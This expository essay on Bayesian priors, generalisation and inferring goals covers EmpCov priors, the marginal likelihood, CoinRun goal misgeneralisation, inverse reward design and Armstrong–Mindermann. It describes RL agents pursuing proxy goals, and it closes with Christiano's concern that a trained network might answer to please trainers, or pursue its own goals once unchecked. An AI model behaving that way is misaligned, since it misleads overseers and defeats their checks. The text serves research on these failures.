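The gains were broader for the fully connected network on MNIST and the convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They extended to domain shift, in which the test images come from a different but related dataset. Izmailov and colleagues tested the MNIST network on photographed house numbers and the CIFAR-10 network on STL-10, a set of photographs that shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. With EmpCov, HMC was competitive with deep ensembles on these tests, although MAP still did better on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast.

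### Ten pixels that reveal the label

In another kind of covariate shift, a feature that predicted the label perfectly in training is missing at test time. In the Shift-MNIST dataset, each training image has ten added pixels that together reveal the digit's class. A network can fit the training labels from the digit, the added pixels, or both, and its performance on the test images shows how much it relied on the digit. Izmailov and colleagues report accuracy (in percent) and average log-likelihood per test image.

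| Method | Accuracy, fully connected | Accuracy, convolutional | Log-likelihood, fully connected | Log-likelihood, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, Gaussian prior | 90.83 | 64.27 | −0.598 | −1.326 |
| HMC, EmpCov prior | 86.95 | 64.41 | −1.146 | −1.450 |
| MAP | 88.70 | 48.63 | −0.527 | −2.206 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.73 | 72.99 | −0.527 | −1.041 |

In the fully connected network, EmpCov was almost 4 percentage points less accurate than the Gaussian prior. The loss in log-likelihood is more serious, equivalent to a drop from 55% to 32% in the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct digit. In the convolutional network, the two priors were about equally accurate, but EmpCov again had the lower log-likelihood.

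EmpCov puts a wider prior on the weights of the misleading pixels because those pixels vary across the training images. Suppose each of ten classes lights up a different pixel that was previously always black. Each pixel is then on in a tenth of the training images, with a variance of 0.09. With α = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the prior standard deviation of a weight on such a pixel rises from 0.01 to 0.3. Izmailov and colleagues found that the ten pixels contribute heavily to the largest principal components of the Shift-MNIST images, so networks sampled with EmpCov have larger weights on them. These networks' predictions change more when the pixels stay dark at test time.

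The convolutional version of EmpCov may be less affected because it uses the covariance of patches. A 28 × 28 image contains 784 patches of 5 × 5 pixels, counting those that overlap the edge, and each pixel appears in at most 25 of them. The misleading pixels therefore contribute little to the covariance.

Under the Gaussian prior, HMC did better than MAP here with both networks, but it did much worse than MAP on noisy digits. The improvement here may be because an average over many networks can include some that rely mainly on the digit, whereas a MAP solution depends on the mixture of features found in one training run. The deep ensemble's large gain over MAP with the convolutional network fits this explanation, although the experiment did not test it directly.

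No method that uses only the inputs could have avoided this problem reliably. If the ten pixels were the correct feature and the digit were irrelevant, the training images could be exactly the same, which would make EmpCov the same too. Izmailov and colleagues give a similar example of digits written on many different wallpapers. If the wallpaper varies far more than the digits, EmpCov gives large weights to the wallpaper and restricts the features that identify the digit.

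They also tried priors whose variance depends only on the rank of each principal component, decreasing by a constant factor from one component to the next. A faster decrease helped with Gaussian noise but hurt when the digits were moved sideways or covered in fog, so the best rate depends on which shift the modeller expects.

Collecting more unlabelled inputs does not remove the problem either. Suppose the labelled photographs still show only indoor cats and outdoor dogs, but the modeller computes Σ from a larger unlabelled collection. In that collection the two features vary independently, the animal with variance 1 and the background with variance 4. With α = 1 and a negligible ε, the weights have independent priors with the same variances, 1 and 4. After the labels establish that w₁ + w₂ = 1, the background gets 80% of the total weight on average, because backgrounds vary more.

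### Choosing prior settings from the labels

The labels seem more promising, because they at least concern the thing to be predicted. In empirical Bayes, the modeller leaves some settings θ of the prior open, such as its variance or length scale, and chooses the values that maximise the marginal likelihood of the training labels. The likelihood depends only on the function's values at the training inputs, so

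$$p(D \mid \theta) = \int p(D \mid f_X)\, p(f_X \mid \theta)\, df_X$$

The new value f\* does not appear in this formula, so two settings that give the same prior over f_X have the same marginal likelihood, however much they differ in p(f\*|f_X).

The two-feature model illustrates this problem. The labels depend only on w₁ + w₂, which has prior variance a + b. If the data fix the sum at 1, the marginal likelihood is proportional to the density of N(0, a + b) at 1. That density is 0.161 both for a = 4, b = 1 and for a = 1, b = 4. Yet for the animal alone, the model predicts 0.8 under the first prior and 0.2 under the second. Empirical Bayes would choose a + b = 1 and leave the ratio of a to b undetermined.

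Empirical Bayes can still affect an unconstrained prediction if the same prior setting affects predictions at both the training inputs and the new input. If the modeller requires a = b, the best shared variance is 0.5, and the prediction at (1, −1) has a variance of 1 rather than the 2 it had with a = b = 1. If the labels had shown the sum to be 3, the best shared variance would be 4.5 and the variance at (1, −1) would be 9. The labels contain no information about w₁ − w₂, and they affect its variance only because the modeller gave both weights the same prior variance.

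Using labels from one region to set the prior in another can work well. A Gaussian process with a single length scale assumes that the function is equally smooth everywhere, so labels in one region can help estimate how quickly predictions should become uncertain in another. If the modeller gave the second region its own length scale, labels from the first would not help estimate it.

*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) explains why the marginal likelihood is attractive for choosing between models that fit equally well. Its values add up to 1 over all possible datasets, so a model that could have produced many datasets must give each of them a low probability. The paper compares f(x) = w₁x with a 100-term polynomial, both with N(0, 1) priors on the weights. Both can fit a straight line, but the first is much more likely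 to generate one. For the same reason, the marginal likelihood can detect real constraints, such as a symmetry that makes rotated images share a label. Such a constraint also applies to new inputs, so it can determine predictions far from the training data.

However, favoring constrained models does not help choose between two constraints that fit equally well. "Use only the animal" sets w₂ = 0, and "use only the background" sets w₁ = 0. If the remaining weight has an N(0, 1) prior, both models have a marginal likelihood of 0.242. This is higher than for any of the three priors in the earlier table, so empirical Bayes would rank the two rules equally, and both above a mixture of the features.

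### Where the marginal likelihood misleads

Even for inputs like those in training, the marginal likelihood is an unreliable guide to predictive performance. Lotfi and colleagues use the word "generalisation" for performance on new examples from the same distribution as the training data, and they find failures even by this standard. The reason is visible when the log marginal likelihood is split into a sum over examples:

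$$\log p(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(D_i \mid D_1, \dots, D_{i-1})$$

Each term measures how well the model predicts one label after seeing all the previous ones. The early terms depend heavily on the prior and may have little to do with how well the model predicts after training on the whole dataset.

One example used 100 noisy points generated from a sum of sine and cosine waves of nine frequencies, and compared a model with all nine frequencies to one with only three. After about 50 points, the nine-frequency model predicted new labels better. But its log marginal likelihood was only 28.9, compared with 53.8 for the three-frequency model, because it had predicted the first few labels so badly. The marginal likelihood remained higher for the three-frequency model until there were nearly 300 points.

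They also ranked 25 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, using an approximation to the marginal likelihood. With a narrow prior on the weights, networks with a higher marginal likelihood tended to have better test accuracy. As they widened the prior, the correlation turned negative, although the test accuracies hardly changed. The approximation partly caused this reversal, because it fits a single Gaussian around one solution and heavily penalises networks with many weights. Optimising the width of the prior for each network made the correlation positive again, but they found no general rule for how many settings to optimise.

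A prior with too many adjustable settings can instead overfit the training data. Lotfi and colleagues used a small neural network as the mean function of a Gaussian process and trained it by maximising the marginal likelihood. The mean function overfitted the training labels, and the predictions outside the training region were poor and overconfident.

Fitting the prior to the training labels can create false confidence, as in the Gaussian process with a single training label of 2. With mean 0, prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.01, the label has a density of 0.055. Choosing the mean and prior variance to maximize this density gives a mean of 2 and a prior variance of zero, which raises the density to 3.99. If the mean function is constant, the model then predicts exactly 2 at every input, with no uncertainty about the function. Under the original prior, the same label left the function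 highly uncertain three length scales away. The false confidence comes from using the label twice, first to build the prior and then to update it.

Lotfi and colleagues propose a partial remedy, the conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the early terms of the sum and scores only the later ones. In the example with waves, it gave the correct model a much higher score, and for the image classifiers it correlated positively with test accuracy at every prior width they tried. They warn that it does not prevent overfitting, because the modeller is still fitting settings to the labels being scored. Like the full version, it scores only predictions at training inputs, so the priors with a = 4, b = 1 and a = 1, b = 4 still tie.

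### Copying the weights that training finds

A looser way to use the labels is to train networks in the ordinary way, look at their weights and choose a family of priors that resembles the weights' distribution. Fortuin, Ober and colleagues did this for several kinds of image classifier in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021). In fully connected networks, very large and very small weights were more common than under a Gaussian. In convolutional networks, neighbouring weights within a filter tended to be similar, so they proposed a Gaussian prior in which the correlation between two weights falls exponentially with the distance between their positions in the filter.

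Fortuin and colleagues compare the procedure to empirical Bayes with a person in the loop. They think the risk of overfitting is small, because they took only the general shape of the distribution from the trained networks and did not fit its parameters.

These priors improved predictions on familiar images in the cold posterior experiments, but their results on unfamiliar images were mixed. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, heavy-tailed priors gave less reliable probabilities on rotated digits than the Gaussian prior did, and detected images of clothing about as well. In networks trained on clothing, they gave more reliable probabilities than the Gaussian prior but were worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

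This is unsurprising, because trained weights contain little information about unconstrained directions. Fortuin and colleagues trained their networks without weight decay, so a weight on an always-black pixel kept its random starting value. Such weights may be one reason so many weights in the MNIST networks were close to zero. If so, a prior that copies this pattern partly copies the choice of initialisation.

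The same objection applies to centring a prior on the weights of a network trained on the same data. Krishnan, Subedar and Tickoo proposed this in 2020 as MOPED. They train an ordinary network by maximum likelihood, then use its weights as the prior means of a Bayesian network. This gives the approximate posterior a good starting region, but the first network's weights add no information about directions that the data don't constrain.

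### Priors from other datasets

Another dataset can provide information that the training data lack. The simplest way to use it is to train a network on a source task, take its weights w₀, and use the prior N(w₀, s²I) for the new task. The weights move away from w₀ in directions that the new data constrain. In unconstrained directions, the posterior mean and the MAP solution stay at the pretrained value instead of zero. If w₀ = (2, 0) in the two-feature model and the new labels establish that w₁ + w₂ = 1, the posterior mean is (1.5, −0.5). The labels change the sum from 2 to 1 and leave the difference w₁ − w₂ at 2.

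Ordinary fine-tuning starts training on the new task from w₀ and has the same effect, because the gradient is zero along an unconstrained direction. But a starting point doesn't indicate which pretrained weights the source data determined well. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues addressed this in *Pre-Train Your Loss* (2022) by fitting a Gaussian to the posterior from the source task, widening it to allow for differences between the tasks, and using it as the prior for the new one. They reported better performance from less data on several image tasks.

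A source dataset's contribution is easy to calculate in the two-feature model. In this example, the weights start with N(0, 1) priors, and the source data are nine labels of 1, each with noise of variance 1. The posterior becomes the prior for the new task, in which the two features always agree and the labels establish that w₁ + w₂ = 1. Each cell gives the mean and variance of the prediction.

| Source inputs | Animal only, (1, 0) | Background only, (0, 1) |
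|---|---|---|
| No source data | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Both features together, (1, 1) | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Animal only, (1, 0) | 0.91, 0.09 | 0.09, 0.09 |
| Background only, (0, 1) | 0.09, 0.09 | 0.91, 0.09 |

Nine source labels can inform the split between the two features, which no number of labels from the new task could do, provided that the source inputs separate the features. If the features coincide in the source data as they do in the new task, the source data make no difference to the split. Multiplying the source posterior's covariance by 10 would leave all the means in the table unchanged and, where the source inputs separate the features, would raise the variances from 0.09 to 0.91. The modeller can therefore widen the source posterior to express doubt about whether the tasks are alike, but this changes only the confidence in the split.

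Meta-learning uses many earlier tasks and learns the settings of the prior instead of a single set of weights. The usual method is to choose the θ that maximises the total log marginal likelihood over all the tasks:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(D_k \mid \theta)$$

Suppose each earlier task has its own weights, with w₁ drawn from N(0, a) and w₂ from N(0, b), and enough varied data to determine both. The average of w₁² over the tasks estimates a, and the average of w₂² estimates b. If these estimates are 4 and 1, the animal will get 80% of the credit in a new task where the features always agree. Empirical Bayes still has a blind spot, but it now depends on the inputs of all the tasks together. If the features also agree in every earlier task, we can estimate only the sum a + b.

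Even a mean function is safer to learn from a collection of tasks than from a single dataset, because the new task's labels are not used to choose θ. But θ can still overfit the collection. A variance estimated from K tasks has a relative standard error of √(2/K), which is 63% for five tasks and 6% for 500.

### Who chooses the other data?

The table also illustrates an objection to learned priors. The same procedure credits either the animal or the background, depending on which source data the modeller chose. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Exactness at Inference* about systems that search for a formula or program using a given vocabulary of operations. Some people object that a designer who chooses the vocabulary by hand builds in the answer. Rocha and colleagues reply that a neural network relies on similar choices, such as its architecture and starting weights,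 because the data do not select among weight settings that fit equally well. A system could instead learn its vocabulary from earlier tasks, but they argue that this "relocates the choice" to the selection of those tasks.

One of their experiments shows how much the vocabulary matters. The function was sin(x² + y²), and the training points were between 1 and 2.2 from the origin. A search over formulas that could use the sine recovered the function exactly. The formula repeats, which means the training data already determined the answers to 56% of the test questions at distances of up to 4. An ensemble of six neural networks had an average error of 4.43 on those questions, although the function stays between −1 and 1. When Rocha and colleagues removed the sine from the vocabulary, the search returned a wrong formula. A vocabulary learned from earlier tasks would presumably lack the sine too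 if none of those tasks involved anything periodic.

The argument also applies to weight priors, and it is correct within its scope. No calculation on the new task's data can show that "animal only" was the right source dataset, because both choices fit those data equally well. Ebtekar and colleagues raised the same difficulty about learning from a sequence of earlier problems.

But relocating a choice can make it much easier. A modeller who wanted to favour the animal by hand would need to specify how millions of weights should respond to fur, ears and legs in every position and light. With pretraining, the modeller only has to choose source labels that name the animal and photographs that show animals in varied places. The photographs supply the details, including many that the modeller does not know. In the two-feature model, the modeller decided only where to collect the nine labels and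 did not need to know that they would average 1.

Other people can also examine the choice of source data. Rocha and colleagues prefer an explicit vocabulary to a neural network partly because people can read, dispute and replace the vocabulary. People can't read a prior centred on a million pretrained weights, but they can look through the source photographs and count, for example, how many show dogs on sofas.

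Such a check finds only the coincidences somebody thinks to look for. Suppose the source photographs show dogs in every kind of room, but every dog wears a collar and no cat does. A network pretrained on them may have learned to identify dogs by their collars, and if the new training photographs have the same pattern, they will not correct this. The new classifier would label the dog on the sofa correctly as long as it wore a collar. To find the mistake, the modeller would need photographs of dogs without collars or cats with them.

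## Goals that fit the training data equally well

A classifier that recognises dogs by their collars gives some wrong labels, whereas a program that acts can skilfully pursue something its designer did not want. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and training adjusts its network to earn more of them. The intended goal is what the designer wanted the agent to pursue. A proxy goal is a different goal, but pursuing it earns the same rewards throughout training, so the rewards do not distinguish the two.

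### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example uses CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level, must get past obstacles, and earns a reward only for collecting a coin at the far right. The game generates its levels automatically, so researchers can train an agent on as many as they like.

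Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 game levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always next to the wall at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

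An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so the share of coins it collects means little without a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a policy that chose at random between three ways of moving right. They think the trained agent may have done slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues compared their agent with a policy that treats the coin as invisible. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often, so the coin may have slightly influenced its behaviour.

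Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing it in more reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level. That agent then collected coins anywhere, including in parts of the level where it had never seen one. A similar change worked less well in a maze where a mouse had to find cheese. Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around one corner, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

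### What the training levels could decide

The reward might come from touching the coin or from reaching the right-hand end. In every original training level, both hypotheses predict the same reward at the same moment, so the prior odds between them never change.

A level with the coin in the middle can change the odds between the goals, as a photograph of a dog indoors could for the cat and dog classifier. If each such level multiplies the odds in favour of the coin by 99, three of them multiply the odds by nearly a million. Randomising the coin's position in 2% of 100,000 levels gives about 2,000 such levels, far more than a Bayesian learner would need.

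But Langosco and colleagues did not train the agent by Bayesian inference. They used a standard method that repeatedly adjusts one network's weights to make well-rewarded actions more probable. It does not compute a posterior or average over possible goals, and the network need not represent either hypothesis. The closest equivalent to a prior is everything besides the rewards that affects which solution training finds, such as the architecture, the starting weights and the update rule. Langosco and colleagues expect these to favour proxies that use simpler features or give reward more often than the intended goal. Running right, for example, does not require recognising a coin. Networks with random weights also often compute simple functions.

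The trained network did not contain one consistent goal either. Its two outputs were an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin did not discernibly change them. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases, the agent passed through the wall and kept moving right, although the critic's estimates were highest just before it. The coin, the wall and the right-hand end always came together in training, so nothing forced the actor and critic to depend on the same one.

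### Searching for levels that separate the goals

One remedy is to look for training levels on which the goals differ. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if a policy can be optimal for the proxy goal but do badly on the intended one. The paper studies what happens when such levels are rare in training and common afterwards.

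Ordinary training maximises the average reward over levels. Suppose a perfect score is 1 and 1% of the levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy might score 1 on the ordinary levels and 0 on the distinguishing ones, for an average of 0.99. Training never finds the exact optimum, and if it stops at some policy within 0.01 of the best average, it could stop at this one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the error that training tolerates, some policy that training could accept is optimal for the proxy and does badly after the shift.

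If 1% of training levels distinguish between the goals, those levels count for 1% of an average, however many there are. Bayesian inference instead accumulates evidence from each one, so with 100,000 levels, the combined evidence from the 1,000 distinguishing levels outweighs any reasonable prior odds.

The alternative they study is based on regret, the shortfall from the best achievable score on a level. For a policy π and a level θ,

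$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta)$$

where V is the expected score under the intended goal. Minimax training looks for the policy whose largest expected regret, over every possible mixture of levels, is as small as possible. The policy that pursues the proxy has a regret of 1 on the distinguishing levels, so an adversary that picks levels to maximise regret will keep choosing those. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the agent can see which level it is in, any policy within ε of the minimax optimum scores within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the same levels.

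They tested this in three small grid worlds, two in which a mouse looks for cheese and one in which it collects keys to open chests. Ordinary training produced agents that pursued the proxy until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing in two of the worlds, and around 1% in the third. The regret-based methods stored levels with high estimated regret and trained on those. When the proxy was to go to the corner where the cheese usually lay, all of these methods produced agents that looked for the cheese even when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest version, which also edited levels and computed regret exactly, succeeded in all three worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tried, down to 0.001%.

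Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible score on each level, which is feasible only in simple worlds. A more practical version estimated regret using the highest score the agent had achieved on the level. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests environment. Agents rarely got a high score on a distinguishing level by chance, so the estimates were unreliable. When the original training levels included no distinguishing ones, editing could prevent the failure only if the edits could create some.

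Minimax training changes the training levels so that the data constrain a prediction they previously left open. It does not improve the prior. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the designer can train the agent on levels that distinguish the goals, and that the reward is correct on those levels. Both assumptions hold for a designer who has written a reward for cheese and has a simulator that can move the cheese. If the written reward is wrong in rare situations, the adversary cannot correct it.

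### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Designers often cannot write down the reward they want, because they recognise good behaviour more easily than they can define it. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from a person's behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. There are usually many. Amin and Singh give three reasons in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016):

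- A reward that is the same for every action makes all behaviour optimal, including whatever the person did.
- Some changes to a reward, such as doubling it everywhere, do not affect which behaviour is best.
- Two rewards that disagree elsewhere may recommend the same behaviour in the situations observed.

More data of the same kind does not remove the ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups together all the rewards that would produce the same data, even in unlimited amounts. Whether the differences within a group matter depends on how the reward will be used. Doubling every reward is harmless if an agent only has to choose the best action, but the choice between two rewards matters if they make different actions best in a new situation. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022)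 notes that combining behaviour from several tasks can narrow the group, as levels with the coin in different places did for CoinRun.

The Bayesian version, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, puts a prior on the reward function R. As *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains, it assumes that people choose better actions more often, but not always:

$$p(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_R(s, a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q_R(s, b)}}$$

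Here Q_R(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in situation s, and a larger β means the person makes fewer mistakes. Bayes' theorem gives a posterior over reward functions. If several reward functions predict the same choices, the prior determines their relative probabilities.

For example, suppose somebody chooses coffee over tea 73% of the time. With β = 1, this means coffee's reward is 1 higher than tea's. Suppose also that the rewards of tea, coffee and cake have independent N(0, 1) priors, and that cake was never on offer. Coffee's reward then has a posterior mean of 0.5, cake's reward keeps its prior, and there is a 34% probability that the person would prefer cake to coffee. If the prior mean for cake had been 2, the probability would be 89%. More choices between tea and coffee would not change either figure.

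The usual priors contain little knowledge about people. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes priors that treat the reward of each action in each situation as independent, with a uniform, Gaussian or Laplace distribution. These are convenient choices, much like independent Gaussians on a network's weights.

Summarising the posterior with one reward function hides the ambiguity. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports Choi and Kim's finding that optimal behaviour under the posterior mean reward can contradict the person's own behaviour, because the mean includes many rewards that do not fit what the person did. Choi and Kim use the MAP reward instead. But the data do not constrain the reward for cake, so its MAP value is the peak of the prior.

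### A terrain the designer forgot

A written reward function is evidence of what its designer wants, but it may be reliable only in the situations the designer had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turns this idea into a method. In its example, a robot should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer tests it on maps of dirt and grass and doesn't think of lava. If the robot later encounters lava and follows the written reward literally, it may drive straight through.

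The reward for a route is a weighted sum w · φ, where φ counts features of the route such as the number of grass squares. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, M̃ the training map, and φ̃ the average features of the routes that w̃ produces on that map. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in training. The posterior for the true weights is then

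$$p(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\varphi}}}{Z(w)}\; p(w)$$

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written.

The training map has no lava, so every route has a lava count of zero and the true weight on lava drops out of both the numerator and Z(w). If that weight's prior is independent of the other weights, its posterior is the same as its prior, as with a network weight on a pixel that is always black. The weight the designer wrote for lava doesn't affect this posterior, because any other value would have produced the same behaviour in training.

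A robot that is uncertain about lava may still drive through it. Suppose the prior for the lava weight is N(0, 1), and the extra distance of going round the lava reduces reward by 1. Crossing one lava square has an expected reward of 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward will cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw samples from the posterior and plan for the worst of them. The worst of 100 draws from N(0, 1) is typically about −2.5, so the robot takes the detour. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the worst draw would be about −0.25 and the robot would drive through. Its caution therefore depends on how wide a prior the modeller chose for a feature nobody had thought about.

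In simulations, a smaller share of runs entered lava with this method than when the robot followed the written reward literally. The method also worked when the robot had no lava detector and received only a list of 50 numbers for each square. All the methods did much worse when the written reward depended on a classifier whose only classes were dirt, grass and target, because it sometimes classified lava as the target.

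Another of their tests closely resembles the model with two features that always agree. Two sensors identify the terrain correctly in training, but at test time one classifies some squares as the target and the other classifies them as grass. The written reward relies on one sensor, but a reward that relies on the other explains the training behaviour equally well. The robot plans for the worst case, so it goes to a target on which both sensors agree.

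Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. They also point out that the method needs a prior that gives some probability to the true reward or a reward close to it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also relies on a prior over true rewards. Neither paper explains where a prior that distinguishes gold from lava would come from.

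### Preferences or mistakes

So far we have assumed that the person makes only random errors. Real people also make systematic errors, so their behaviour depends on both what they want and how they plan, and neither is known. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a planner p and a reward R. The planner is a function that turns any reward into a policy, and the pair is compatible with the person's actual policy π if p(R) = π.

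Any reward function is compatible with the policy π if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs π. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether a preference for simple explanations could pick out the right pair of planner and reward function. They find that three absurd pairs are very simple.

| Planner | Reward | What the person is supposed to be like |
|---|---|---|
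| Outputs π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 otherwise | Wants exactly what they do, and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 otherwise | Wants the opposite, and always errs |

They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short addition to the program for any compatible pair, including the true one, can compute π from that pair and then build any of the three absurd pairs from π. If the true pair needs a million bits and the addition needs 50, each absurd pair needs at most 1,000,050. The true pair can therefore be at most slightly simpler than the absurd ones.

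Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true pair of planner and reward function is probably far more complex, because it has to describe human error in detail. They call this a conjecture and don't prove it. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to include such facts. If the true pair needed 1,000 more bits than an absurd one, a prior that halves the probability for each bit would make the true pair 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less probable.

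They also show that reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged. A person who likes company and seeks it sensibly acts just like one who hates company but plans so badly that they always seek it. The two descriptions are almost the same length, but a machine that helped the first person find company would make the second miserable.

Watching the person in more situations cannot help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. This ambiguity is therefore more serious than the one Amin and Singh describe, which observation in enough different environments can partly resolve. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, without any assumption about the planner, any policy a machine adopts has at least half the maximum possible regret under some possible reward.

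Some critics reply that this argument proves too much. A history of the universe can also be divided into laws and starting conditions in absurd ways, yet physicists have done well by favouring simplicity. But physicists mostly want predictions, and the absurd pairs predict a person's behaviour perfectly. The trouble comes from using the reward as a machine's goal rather than for prediction.

Pairs of "almost the same length" can still differ greatly in prior probability, and no data can change the odds between compatible pairs. If reversing the signs adds ten bits, the prior favours the unreversed pair by 1,024 to 1. However, which pair needs the extra bits depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in some contrived languages the true pair is the simplest of all. Their argument therefore shows that simplicity does not reliably favour the true pair, though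 a particular simplicity prior could still do so. They extend the result to measures that also count computing time, but for two of the three absurd pairs the extension requires a planner that can read the program for the reward.

A third possibility is to look at how the person decides. In their example, Alice holds a full house at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think her hand is better, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, because he seems confident, that his hand is better. Either would lead her to call. If her decision procedure estimates her chances from the cards, she seems to want the money. But this conclusion depends on knowing which part of the procedure represents the cards, and nobody has labelled the parts of a brain.

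People nevertheless often agree about what others want and when they make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions not learned from observation, and call these normative assumptions. They see promise in modest normative assumptions, such as starting with a planner that makes only random errors and letting it adapt to a person's systematic errors. In Bayesian terms, such an assumption is a prior over planners.

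### Three things a prior over goals can do

When two goals fit the training data equally well, a prior can favour the intended goal, favour the proxy, or give both enough probability that the agent's uncertainty affects what it does. To compare these cases, suppose a CoinRun agent has time to reach either the coin or the end of the level, but not both. The designer intended the coin, so reaching it earns 1 and reaching the end earns 0. Asking the designer first subtracts 0.05.

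| Prior probability that the coin is the goal | Expected value without asking | Expected value with asking | What the agent does | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | Goes to the coin | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.95 | Runs to the end | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | Asks, then goes to the coin | 0.95 |

The first two agents are equally confident, and training gives neither a reason to become less confident. A prior that strongly favours the proxy therefore leads the agent to pursue the wrong goal and also removes its reason to ask. The third agent gives up a little value by asking, but this protects it against either mistake. If it could not ask and simply maximised expected reward, it would go to the coin whether its prior on that goal was 0.51 or 0.99.

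Armstrong and colleagues tried something like the third option in CoinRun, using a proprietary method from their company, Aligned AI. The method explored 50 new levels without receiving any reward and produced two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. An agent that maximised the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. When a person told the system which candidate was correct, the figure rose to 71.70%, though some of that gain may have come from 100,000 steps of extra training on the new kind of level.

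Two candidate goals were enough because the researchers had built an environment with one obvious proxy. Langosco and colleagues mention that heading for a tall wall that faces left would also explain much of the behaviour, and countless other goals are possible. An agent cannot protect itself against all of them, because if every reward function remains plausible, Armstrong and Mindermann's result on regret applies and every policy is terrible for some of them. Even a prior designed to preserve doubt has to make most goals very improbable, including most of those that fit the training data.

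Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, observe that a model generalises well if its built-in preferences match the structure of the world. But the goal a designer intends need not follow from that structure, so such preferences may not be enough to favour it. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that was the right choice depends on whether the designer wanted yellow things or lines, and the training would have been identical either way.

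A prior can reliably favour the intended goal only if it draws on information that would have been different had the designer wanted something else. A level with the coin in a new place provides such information if the designer's reward is correct there, and so does an earlier task whose rewards distinguished the coin from the wall. The amount needed can be small. Choosing between two equally probable goals takes one bit, and choosing among a thousand takes about ten. In Armstrong and colleagues' experiment, the bit came from a person who looked at two pictures, one typical of each candidate reward, and already knew which was right.

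## Human judgement as the source of the prior

In 2020, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed that people's sense of which explanations are plausible should replace the prior that a network's architecture and training happen to supply. This would use human judgement for much more than choosing between two candidate goals.

He complains that the preferences built into ordinary training, such as the one for small weights, do not resemble what a thoughtful person would believe after studying the same data. So a network needs more examples than it should and can generalise in ways people would reject.

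Christiano thinks this is a safety problem, and *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a detailed critique of his proposal, gives his two reasons. One concerns questions whose answers nobody can check. A network could learn to answer accurately, or to give whatever answer would look best to its trainers. If the trainers check carefully, the two policies agree on every question that can be checked, so the training labels don't change the odds between them. Christiano suspects that the second policy is often much simpler, because it needs only a model of what people accept.

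His other reason is that the network might predict well by implementing an agent with its own goals, which could stop predicting well once nobody can check its predictions. He first made this argument about an idealised predictor with unlimited computing power.

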